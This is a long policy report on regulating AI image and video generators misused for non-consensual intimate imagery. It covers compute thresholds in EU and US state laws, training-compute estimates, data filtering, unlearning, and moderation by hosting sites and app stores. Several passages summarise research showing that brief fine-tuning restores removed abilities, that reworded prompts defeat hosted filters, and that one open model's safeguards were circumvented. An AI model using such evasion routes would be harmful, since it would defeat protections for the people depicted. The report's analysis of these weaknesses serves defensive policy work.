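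New York and Illinois have passed laws that *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) calls "substantially harmonized" with California's. The dates and penalties below come partly from *New York joins California* (Davis Polk, 2026), *New York Amends the RAISE Act* (Morrison Foerster) and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

| State law | Signed | In force | Distinctive feature |
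|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Final version in March 2026 | January 2027 | Penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | July 2026 | January 2027, with the main duties from 2028 | A yearly audit by an independent firm |

The United States has no federal compute threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The current order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), uses tests of hacking ability instead of a compute threshold, and participation is voluntary.

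In July 2026, two Republican representatives proposed going further with the FRONTIER Act, under which a developer's duties would depend on its size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). But by mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

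### How much computing does a fine-tune need?

The Commission's guidelines describe two ways to estimate training compute. The first starts from the hardware:

FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

The second starts from the model. For each token of training data (in image models, a small patch of a picture), a typical network performs about two operations per weight to make its prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the weights:

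FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For a LoRA, take the 15 minutes that the online tutorial advertised. A high-end gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 has a peak of about 1.65 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the precision people usually use for training. Rounding this down to 1.5 × 10¹⁴ and assuming that training achieves 40% of it gives

900 seconds × 1.5 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 = 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

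The EU's threshold for systemic risk is about 185 million times the compute used in this run. Many people train for longer, but the threshold would still be about nine million times the compute of a run that lasted ten times as long on a card twice as fast.

The base models used far more compute. Stable Diffusion 1's developers reported using about 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025) describes an open video model trained for about $200,000, or 100,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips at the paper's price of $2 an hour. Alibaba has not published the training compute of its video model Wan 2.1, so the estimate below assumes between one and ten trillion tokens for the 14-billion-weight version. The upper end of the estimate is also three times what the second formula gives, because comparing every part of a long, high-resolution clip with every other part takes many extra operations.

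| Training run | Main assumptions | Estimated FLOP | Times below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A LoRA of one person | 15 minutes on a gaming card, 40% of peak | 5.4 × 10¹⁶ | 185 million |
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 150,000 A100-hours, 30% of peak | 5 × 10²² | 200 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 100,000 H200-hours, 30% of peak | 1.1 × 10²³ | 90 |
| Wan 2.1, 14 billion weights | 1 to 10 trillion tokens | 8 × 10²² to 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 4 to 120 |

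The figure for Open-Sora excludes the compute used to train the image generator its developers started from. Any of these estimates could be wrong by a factor of two or three, but the LoRA would still be far below any legal threshold. Even with the extra operations for long clips, Wan 2.1 could cross 10²⁵ only if Alibaba had used about 40 trillion tokens. Newer video models may be larger.

Stable Diffusion 1, the base of many early abusive fine-tunes, probably falls below even the 10²³ FLOP threshold. It would exceed the threshold only if its chips had averaged about 60% of their peak speed, which is high for a training run of that time. A text-to-image model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose if it can do a wide enough range of tasks, but the Commission would have to treat it as an exception.

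The one-third rule is just as far out of reach for hobbyists. A third of Stable Diffusion 1's training compute is about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 300,000 times what the LoRA used. The gaming card in the example would have to run nonstop for almost nine years to reach it. The Commission set the limit high so that most people who adapt a model would have no duties as its developer.

### Could a lower threshold catch fine-tunes?

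A threshold of 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP would catch this LoRA, but it would also catch any model trained on the same card for 15 minutes. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that helped start the current era of AI, was trained on two gaming cards for five to six days. If the cards ran at 30% of their peak, training took about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, more than eight times the LoRA's total, so a student who repeated the experiment today would have to register it under this threshold.

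The number of models is also a problem. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be. An agency could keep track of a few hundred models, but it could hardly keep track of the hundreds of thousands of LoRAs that people train on Civitai in a year, and it would have no practical way to find the ones people train at home.

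Even a perfectly enforced compute threshold would not separate harmful fine-tunes from harmless ones. Someone who fine-tunes an image generator on 20 photographs of cows uses about as much computing as someone who fine-tunes it on 20 photographs of a classmate. The two differ in their photographs and purpose, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

Lowering the threshold makes more sense as a way to reach base models. A threshold of 10²² FLOP would cover Stable Diffusion 1 and the video models in the table, whose developers are companies that a regulator can identify. These companies also decide whether to filter pornography out of the training data, which affected how people used Stable Diffusion 2. But a threshold only determines which developers the law covers. The duties at 10²³ FLOP concern documentation and copyright, and don't require developers to remove sexual material from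 the training data or test whether the model will undress people. The public summary of training data, if detailed enough, might reveal that a developer used pornography.

Specialised image tools can fall outside the Commission's rules however much computing went into them, because the Commission excludes models that can do only one kind of task. One of its examples of an excluded model is trained with 10²⁴ FLOP for inpainting, the filling-in technique that people have also misused to make NCII. Most face-swap models would probably be excluded for the same reason.

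### The argument for a cheap first filter

Thresholds look better when judged by the purpose their supporters intend. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends them as an initial filter for general models that might cause large-scale harm. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model. Developers can estimate the total before training starts, while many abilities can only be measured afterwards. Outsiders can check a developer's reported total against the number of chips used and how long they ran. The cost of complying also falls on companies that can afford an enormous training run.

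Heim and Koessler propose using compute as an initial filter, not as the only basis for deciding what safeguards a model needs. A model above the threshold gets a closer look, and further tests show whether it needs more restrictions. A false alarm therefore takes up some staff time and a few evaluations. On this view, the filter can let through a LoRA of a celebrity without failing, because it is meant to find models that could help with something like a biological weapon. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) similarly supports using thresholds in law because they offer an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

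Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, doubted that the filter works even for this purpose. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Better data and training methods had repeatedly allowed small models to outperform much larger ones released a year or two earlier. So a fixed threshold would miss dangerous models and burden some that weren't dangerous. Hooker proposed thresholds that change with the field, combined with other measures of risk. Cohere develops models and so had an interest in how governments set such limits, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

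Later models support part of Hooker's criticism. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, that is about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and even at full speed it would be 7.5 × 10²⁴. So gpt-oss-120b, the open model that came close to o3 in biology, was probably below the EU's threshold. The official count could be higher, because the European Commission's *Recital 111* also includes computing used to generate artificial training data, and OpenAI has not published a figure for that.

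Biological models are a clearer gap. Evo 2's developers trained its largest version, with 40 billion weights, on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which comes to roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is more than 20 times the 2023 order's threshold for biological models but less than a quarter of the EU's general threshold. Heim and Koessler also discuss thresholds for particular domains. Such thresholds could catch a specialised model without covering every chatbot of the same size, although the regulator would have to know in advance which domains are dangerous.

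Efficiency gains weaken a fixed threshold every year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 would have taken about 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years later. The estimate has a wide margin of error and comes from text models up to 2023, so it may not hold for current models or every ability.

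Regulators could instead measure "effective compute", which multiplies the raw total by how much more efficient the training method is than an older one. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by a method eight times as efficient would count as 1.6 × 10²⁵. But regulators would need to agree on how to measure efficiency, and much of the appeal of a compute threshold is that developers can calculate a model's training compute from a few known numbers.

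The legal count also misses the computing used when a model runs. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* examines four ways to make a model more capable with less counted training: fine-tuning, reusing an existing model, expanding one, and using more computing when the model runs. With more computing at that stage, a model can work through a problem for longer or make many attempts and keep the best. A model with 40 billion weights uses about as many operations to write half a million words as it took to train the LoRA in the example. This extra computing doesn't add to the model's training total, even if it lets the model solve a problem it would otherwise have failed.

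New York's lawmakers tried to cover smaller models that get their abilities from a larger one. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the act's original text also applied to models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a frontier model or its output. It would have covered some models well below 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Should the threshold go up or down?

There is reason to lower a compute threshold as training becomes more efficient and to raise it as training budgets grow. In October 2026 the technology investor David Sacks objected to a draft federal bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, that set a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that he questioned whether 10²⁵ FLOP was still the frontier and predicted that the rule would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

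Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the purpose of the rule. If the concern is a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a known virus, the threshold should fall as developers find ways to produce that ability with less compute, because the ability doesn't become safer when better models exist. If the aim is to watch the few companies that might develop something new, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes.

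It also matters who can change the threshold. The European Commission must adjust the EU threshold when technology requires it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that California's Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations, but these take effect only if the legislature acts. A California Assembly analysis shows that lawmakers removed the attorney general's proposed power to adjust definitions by regulation. They also excluded models below the compute threshold. This approach gives companies more certainty but makes the law slower to update.

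### Was Grok covered?

Grok shows that a threshold can cover the company responsible for a harm without preventing the harm. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well above both the European and the Californian thresholds. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* counted only three models that California's law covered at the time, from companies including OpenAI and xAI. California includes affiliates' revenue when it classifies a company as a large frontier developer, and X's advertising business alone brings in more than $500 million a year. xAI was therefore very probably a large frontier developer when SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the day after the surge in sexualised images began.

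But the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The term covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. Millions of sexualised images don't meet that definition, so xAI could have followed its catastrophic-risk plan and still launched the same image feature. New York's act was not yet in force, and Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes it as also aimed at catastrophic harm.

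The European position is less clear. The EU's definition of systemic risk includes serious harm to fundamental rights or society, which could cover NCII produced on a large scale. Its Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, lists AI CSAM and NCII among the content that developers should consider when they look for further risks. However, every signatory to the safety chapter must assess four other risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. xAI had signed that chapter.

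Grok 4 was on the market before August 2025, so xAI had until August 2027 to bring it into compliance, though a later version might count as a new model. In any case, the Commission couldn't impose fines under this part of the Act in January 2026. xAI had also described its image generator, Aurora, as a separate network, and it has not published how much compute went into training it. If Aurora was legally a separate model, Grok 4's training compute wouldn't determine whether the strictest duties applied to the model that made the images.

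The threshold could have been useful if the duty attached to it had required companies to test for NCII. xAI was large enough to comply, with the staff and money to test an image feature before launch, and X's later restrictions show that it could limit what the feature did. But a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would still have left out most of the open image editors that do the same thing.

### Would another trigger work better?

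**Developer size** is already part of the American laws. California legislators raised SB 53's revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million during the bill's passage, and New York replaced its compute-based definition of a large developer with the same test. A revenue test is easy to check and spares start-ups the heaviest duties, but revenue has little to do with what a model can do. Stability AI was a small company when it released Stable Diffusion, and somebody who shares a LoRA for free has no revenue from it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that SB 53 still requires smaller developers to publish reports on their models if they train above 10²⁶ FLOP.

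Capability thresholds track the danger more closely than compute thresholds do. Under the federal order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. Developers who take part can give the government access up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The order rules out a mandatory licence. This approach could catch an efficient model that used little training compute, but only if its developer volunteers it for testing.

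Secret tests make it hard for others to judge the threshold. IAPS, an American think tank, noted that the order does not specify which factors will decide a model's status or how much the public will learn about them. The government finalised its framework in August but had not published it as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Testing also costs more than counting operations and can miss abilities that emerge after someone modifies the model. A compute threshold could still help in deciding which models to test first.

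A capability test for NCII can be as simple as the single plain request that AI Forensics gave nine image editors. A regulator could repeat it on any public editor at little cost, whatever the model's size. But the result would apply only to the version tested, because someone could use a LoRA to add the missing ability the next day.

**Number of users** is a suitable measure for harm that spreads through popular services. The EU's criteria for designating a model, as listed by artificialintelligenceact.eu, include whether it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union and how many registered end-users it has. Grok's availability on a large social network would count heavily under these criteria. But people who download an open-weight model often don't register, and a model fine-tuned to depict a classmate can do serious harm with a single user.

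**Type of output** is the trigger that best fits the problem of sexual imagery. A law could attach duties to any model or service that makes realistic images of people, regardless of training compute. The table applies this and the other triggers to three cases from the debate.

| Trigger | Grok | Stable Diffusion 1 | A LoRA made at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Very probably, at least for the chatbot | No | No |
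| More than $500 million in revenue | Yes, if X is included | No | No |
| Advanced hacking ability | Possibly | No | No |
| Many users | Yes | Yes, but many are unregistered | Usually not |
| Realistic images of people | Yes | Yes | Yes, when used with its base model |

The breadth of the last trigger is also its weakness, because it would cover ordinary photo editors, film studios' software and apps for trying on clothes, as well as thousands of hobbyists who make nothing harmful. Any duties would have to be light or very specific, such as refusing to undress the person in an uploaded photograph. Companies that run public services could comply with that, and a regulator could check. Someone who combines a LoRA with a base model on a private computer could ignore it, so for that person the law would have to address the abusive tool or the act of using it.

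## What can developers, hosting sites and app stores do?

Every company between a base model and a finished app can make abuse harder. A developer can filter the training data, alter the weights before release or keep the model on its own servers. Hosting sites and app stores can refuse to carry abusive tools. Safeguards early in this chain affect the most people, but anyone who has the weights can try to undo them.

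### Does removing pornography from the training data work?

The best real-world evidence comes from three generations of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI trained version 1 on web images that included pornography. For version 2, released in November 2022, it removed images that an automatic filter had rated as adult content. After users complained, the company seems to have gone back to training on sexual images for SDXL, released in July 2023, though its technical report doesn't say so. Kamachee and colleagues counted the models on Civitai that people had built on each version and tagged as sexual content. The last column shows these counts divided by the published ratio of sexual to other models.

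| Version | Sexual images in training data | Sexual models | Sexual models per 100 others | Other models, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | Yes | 37,075 | 49 | 76,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Filtered | 186 | 20 | 900 |
| SDXL | Apparently yes | 19,015 | 69 | 28,000 |

Version 2 had about 200 times fewer sexual models than version 1. But it also had about 80 times fewer models of other kinds, so much of the difference was because people hardly used version 2. Relative to other models, sexual ones were only about 2.4 times rarer for version 2.

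That smaller figure could understate the filter's effect, because the filter may be why people left. Reddit users wrote that others had abandoned version 2 because it couldn't make sexual images. They also found it poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles, which removing pornography doesn't obviously explain. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's design and in the community's tastes may have contributed. Anyone who disliked version 2 could also keep using version 1, so the comparison can't show what would have happened if every developer had filtered.

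The main drawback for Stability AI was that it lost users to its own older model. Filtering can also fail because a developer does it badly. Alibaba reported that it had filtered all the training data for Wan 2.1 using scores for sexual content, yet Wan became the leading open model for sexual video. The company gave no further details and didn't answer the researchers' questions.

Some child-safety organisations recommend a different filter, which removes pictures of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content, so that a model can't combine the two. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. The best of more than 20 automatic detectors missed 6% of the pictures of children, which would leave millions in a dataset of billions. The researchers then trained image models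 on filtered data. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for abuse imagery.

They measured difficulty by the number of attempts a user needs for a 95% chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, then

chance of success within n attempts = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With the filtered models, users needed at most 12 attempts, equivalent to a success rate of about 22% per attempt. After the models were further trained on pictures of children, users needed at most one more attempt with filtered models than with unfiltered ones. When the researchers taught the models to depict a particular child, filtering made no significant difference.

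Even a perfect filter would not have helped. To simulate one, the researchers chose a cartoon character that first appeared after Stability AI had trained its model, and brief fine-tuning taught the model to draw it. Filtering out children also had side effects, such as making playgrounds harder to generate with one of the two datasets. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering out children offers "no protection to open-weight models".

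This conclusion is compatible with the Stable Diffusion figures, because a filter that fails against someone willing to fine-tune a model can still change what most other users do. Creţu and colleagues studied what such a person could achieve, while the Civitai counts measure what a large community did.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge from text models

Filtering has held up better in tests on language models. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, some of them on data from which they had removed biology text that could be relevant to weapons. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest version of the filter dropped all the flagged documents, about 8% of the total. In another version, used late in training, a small language model checked the flagged documents and restored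 the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models withstood up to 10,000 fine-tuning steps, each of which updates the weights after a small batch of examples. This was more than ten times as many as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. No defence the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

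Ten thousand steps would also cost little, about $50 of computing by the estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). However, an attacker would also need suitable text to train on. The documents and test questions that O'Brien's group used cost their creators over $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that dangerous material would be harder to assemble than this fairly harmless substitute. If so, the need for expertise and data protects the model more than the price of computing does.

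This obstacle is weaker for specialised biological models, because their training data consist of sequences that researchers share in public databases. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with up to 3 billion weights on data without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80, even in the largest model. The earlier fine-tuning tests on Evo 2 had no unfiltered version of the model for comparison.

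Newer methods try to make filtering more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one 30th of the computing. *Beyond Data Filtering* describes a method in which the developer steers dangerous knowledge into a small part of the network and then deletes that part. This method was more robust to mislabelled training data than filtering was. A developer could also keep the complete version for trusted users and release only the reduced one.

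*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with occasional training steps that made the model worse at medicine. In a model with about one billion weights, undoing this took 2.09 million tokens of medical text, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. That is still only about 0.01% of the model's original training data.

Filtering alone failed far sooner here than in the biology test, where the models withstood training on 300 million tokens. But the tests measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered one, while O'Brien and colleagues mostly checked whether their models could answer specialist questions. The number of steps or tokens a safeguard withstands is therefore a poor measure of its strength unless the tests are the same.

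Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. Bengio and colleagues report that it works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn precise scientific facts from a small number of documents, but can develop a tendency such as producing toxic text without such documents. Sexual imagery is probably also a hard case, because somebody who wants to restore the missing ability can easily find pictures to train on.

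### Can a developer make the weights resist tampering?

If a model has learned something dangerous, its developer can try to remove it through unlearning, which is training that makes the model fail at a chosen subject. Unlearning changes the weights, so users can't simply switch it off as they could with Stability AI's filter for sexual images.

Fine-tuning can often restore unsafe abilities that a developer has removed from a model. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (2025) cites earlier work in which as few as 20 steps of training on harmful images largely restored an image model's unsafe abilities. In its own experiments, training on harmless images could also restore them. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the same problem in every method that an earlier study examined. A user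 who adapts a model to draw cows could therefore weaken its safeguards by accident.

A likely explanation is that unlearning mostly changes how a model uses what it knows. The underlying knowledge stays in the network, and a little more training reconnects it. Researchers working on tamper resistance try to disrupt that knowledge more deeply. In *GIFT* (2025), Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues alternate between two tasks. In one, the model practises on safe images, so that it stays useful. In the other, training lowers this quantity:

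immunisation loss = −(error on harmful images) + β × (distance of internal signals from random noise)

The minus sign rewards the model for doing badly on harmful images. The second term pushes the signals inside the network towards noise when it processes one, which leaves less for an attacker to recover. The number β sets the balance between the two terms.

Kamachee and colleagues report that this method withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual images, a large improvement on 20, while the model could still learn from harmless images. But resistance varied with the subject. When Abdalla and colleagues tested painters' styles, the model resisted fully for only about 600 steps, then began to reproduce the pictures it was training on. An older method blocked relearning more completely but did much more damage to ordinary images. People can adapt a model to harmless subjects only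 if it can still learn, and attackers exploit that same ability.

Researchers also have to choose which attacks to test before a model is released, whereas attackers can study the released model for years and try methods nobody tested. An attacker who has already set up a fine-tuning run can extend it at little extra cost, and one who fails with one model can switch to another.

### What do developers of open video models report?

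Kamachee and colleagues searched the published documents for the ten video model families they had compared and found very little about safeguards.

| Safeguard | Families whose documents mention it |
|---|---|
| Filtering sexual material from the training data | 1 (Wan 2.x, in one sentence) |
| Unlearning or resistance to tampering | 0 |
| Tests for sexual output | 1 (Nvidia's Cosmos) |
| Staged release | 0 |
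| A licence that prohibits NCII | 5 |

The researchers contacted the developers, but only CogVideoX's replied. They said they had filtered the data and run tests but gave no details. Other developers may have taken precautions without describing them, or described them in languages other than English, which the search did not cover. Licences were the most common measure and also the weakest, because they are so hard to enforce on private computers.

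This silence makes it hard to learn from experience. If Alibaba published how it filtered its data, other companies could find out why the filter didn't stop Wan from becoming popular for sexual content. But a company that publishes such details invites criticism that its more secretive competitors avoid.

### Which safeguards disappear when people download a model?

The operator of a hosted model can filter requests, keep logs and verify users' identities. If one filter misses a request, another may still catch the finished image. These measures cost money, use computing power and intrude on the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. Filters also block some harmless requests.

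Users still find ways around these safeguards. Rathi and Radford note that people can, with little effort, find wordings that defeat even filters built to protect frontier models. If the operator offers fine-tuning, users can also use it to override a hosted model's refusals. Stolen accounts weaken identity checks. None of these measures helps if the operator doesn't want to use them, as the Grok episode showed.

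None of these controls applies to a downloaded model. Identity checks, restrictions on inputs and outputs, and oversight of deployment all depend on the developer's control, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models. A developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

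Hosted services can also mark their images as AI-generated, but a local user can remove the mark, and it does little for a person shown in a sexual forgery. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that such images violate a person's dignity even if every viewer knows they are fake, and that forums devoted to deepfakes already label them. They reviewed 39 prominent papers on technical defences against deepfakes. Five mentioned sexual imagery in passing, and none presented a defence designed specifically for NCII.

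A developer can keep control of a model for longer by releasing it in stages. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Each stage gives defenders time to prepare and lets the developer see how people misuse the model. Staging also delays the full release and adds work, which a large company can handle more easily than a university group.

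Releasing a model in stages doesn't make the final weights safe. Anthropic later got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of its attempts. For this reason, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, and judging it by what a well-funded attacker could turn it into. If the remaining risk is too high, the developer should suspend the release.

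### What happened when Civitai banned models of real people?

Once a model is public, hosting sites largely determine how easily people find its fine-tunes. In May 2025, Civitai banned models made to reproduce real people's likenesses. It acted after new regulations and pressure from payment processors, according to Kamachee and colleagues. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) welcomed the decision in a note added to *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*. They expected it to remove all of the nearly 35,000 models they had studied.

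The ban meant that moderators didn't have to judge the purpose of each file. They would have missed many dangerous models, because few of these models looked like tools for NCII. Banning every likeness is simpler to enforce, but it also removes models made for satire or harmless portraits.

Opponents of the ban organised an archive and uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. If all of these came from the set that Hawkins and colleagues studied, they made up about one seventh of it. A public search tool made the copies easy to find.

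Hugging Face's rules already prohibited sexual content made without consent. But in July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that models for making such content were still available more than a week after another news site, 404 Media, had exposed them. When Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of links, the company removed some of the models but left others up and didn't ban the most active uploaders. A few accounts seemed to have uploaded much of the collection, so closing them would have been an easy way to slow its spread.

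Qiwei and colleagues compare such moderation to a game of "whac-a-mole" and write that the models simply moved. That may be too pessimistic. Hugging Face had far fewer copies than the number of models Civitai had promised to remove, although other copies may exist elsewhere. Civitai had also offered search, instructions and paid requests for new models, which an archive of files doesn't replace. But none of these sources includes a count of the abusive images people made before and after the ban, so the ban's effect on victims is unknown.

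Civitai and Hugging Face still have many models to check. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues found over 29,000 models on the two sites whose names include terms people often associate with abusive imagery. A name alone doesn't show what a model is for, so a moderator would have to examine the files. Tensor.art, another hosting site, actively moderates sexual content, which suggests that such moderation is feasible.

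### App stores, advertising and search

Apple and Google both prohibit nudify apps but enforce their rules unevenly. Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) tested 14 search terms in their app stores. Both stores blocked four of the most obvious terms, and Apple blocked a fifth. Using teenage test accounts, researchers still found the 135 apps through the remaining searches, which included ordinary phrases about editing photos. Both companies also showed these accounts ads for nudify apps.

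Parental controls didn't solve the problem, because both stores base age ratings largely on what developers say about their own apps. A developer who describes a nudify app as a photo editor can get it rated as suitable for young teenagers. Neither company suggested turning on the controls when the researchers created the accounts.

Three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked Apple for comment, Apple explicitly banned apps that generate NCII and tightened its rules on hidden features. Google suspended apps and restricted more search terms. Removed apps still worked on phones where the researchers had already installed them. Removal therefore stops new downloads, but existing users lose access only if the operator also shuts down its servers.

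Google's earlier rule for generative AI may explain why fewer face-swap apps lacked safeguards in its store than in Apple's, but the two stores also differ in other ways. Nobody has yet measured whether Apple's new rules reduce abuse.

Platforms could also remove advertisements for services that sell synthetic NCII. The research company Graphika found that spam links to these services increased by more than 2,000% online during 2023. Without advertisements, operators would lose the customers who weren't already looking for such a service. They can respond with new accounts, web addresses and wording, as the network of disguised apps did on Meta's platforms.

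For search engines, the closest measured evidence comes from digital piracy. Kamachee and colleagues cite a review that found that removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11–14%, even though the files remained online. Another study found that users moved towards legal sources when search engines ranked piracy sites lower.

### Are new safeguards pointless once one model is out?

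A developer could argue that making its own model safer achieves nothing, because anyone who wants to misuse it can instead use Stable Diffusion 1 or Wan 2.x, which are already on people's computers. The history of Stable Diffusion 2 supports this view, since people who wanted sexual images mostly stayed with version 1 or later moved to SDXL.

One person's work to remove a model's safeguards can also serve many others. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* distinguishes ordinary users from skilled developers, professional teams and well-funded groups. Only some of them can remove safeguards, but any who do can upload the modified model for ordinary users to download. Even if a safeguard takes an expert a week to break, everyone else may only need to search for the modified model.

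Kamachee and colleagues reply that safeguards don't have to stop everyone. Many people who make NCII are teenagers with little technical skill, and some of them will give up if the easy tools disappear. Extra effort, cost or delay also gives people time to reconsider. New safeguards can't recall an old model, but they can keep its users from getting more realistic images or longer videos.

The comparison with piracy only partly fits. Someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, but there is no legal way to make NCII of an unwilling classmate. A pirate also has to search again for each new film, while someone with a working image editor can use it on any number of people. Both differences could make friction less effective against NCII. But a teenager acting on impulse may be easier to deter than someone determined to save money.

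Grok provides more direct evidence. X's payment requirement added a cost and tied the user to a payment card, and the number of public images fell even though the images were technically no harder to produce. Some users probably moved to Grok's separate app, where their images were private, so the fall in public images doesn't measure the fall in abuse.

How much friction helps also depends on whether one counts images or victims. As an invented example, suppose that 90 casual users each make two images of one person, while ten determined offenders each make 100 images in total, spread across three people. If no two users target the same person, together they make 1,180 images of 120 people. A measure that stops 80% of the casual users and none of the determined ones prevents 144 images, or 12% of the total, but it protects 72 people, or 60% of the victims.

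Dark-web forum members who already train their own models resemble the ten determined offenders, and bans on public sites and in app stores will rarely stop them. Filtering the training data of future base models might slow them down, but the experiments with image models suggest that they could restore what was filtered out. These measures can still limit how many newcomers go on to train their own models.

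Friction is less reassuring for biological weapons, because one success could be a catastrophe even if a safeguard stopped every casual user. Its value there depends on whether it blocks the few people with both the intention and the practical skill. Filtering is most useful if those people lack the knowledge it removes and can't easily find it elsewhere, and least useful if they are trained scientists who already have it.

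## What do laws against abusive tools and uses reach?

Criminal law applies to someone who fine-tunes a model at home, even though they can ignore a hosting site's rules and stay far below any compute threshold. Whatever the size of the model, laws against abuse can target the tool, the person who makes an image, the person who shares it or the platform that carries it.

| Target | European Union | United Kingdom | United States (federal law) |
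|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Banned from the market since 2 December 2026 | Offence for AI CSAM tools in a 2025 bill | No general ban on image tools |
| Maker | Mostly left to national criminal law | Crime to create NCII since February 2026 | Crime for AI CSAM, no general offence for images of adults |
| Sharer | Member states must make sharing a crime by June 2027 | Crime | Crime since May 2025 |
| Platform | Must act on illegal content, with no fixed deadline | Removal within 48 hours | Removal within 48 hours |

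### The EU's ban on nudification systems

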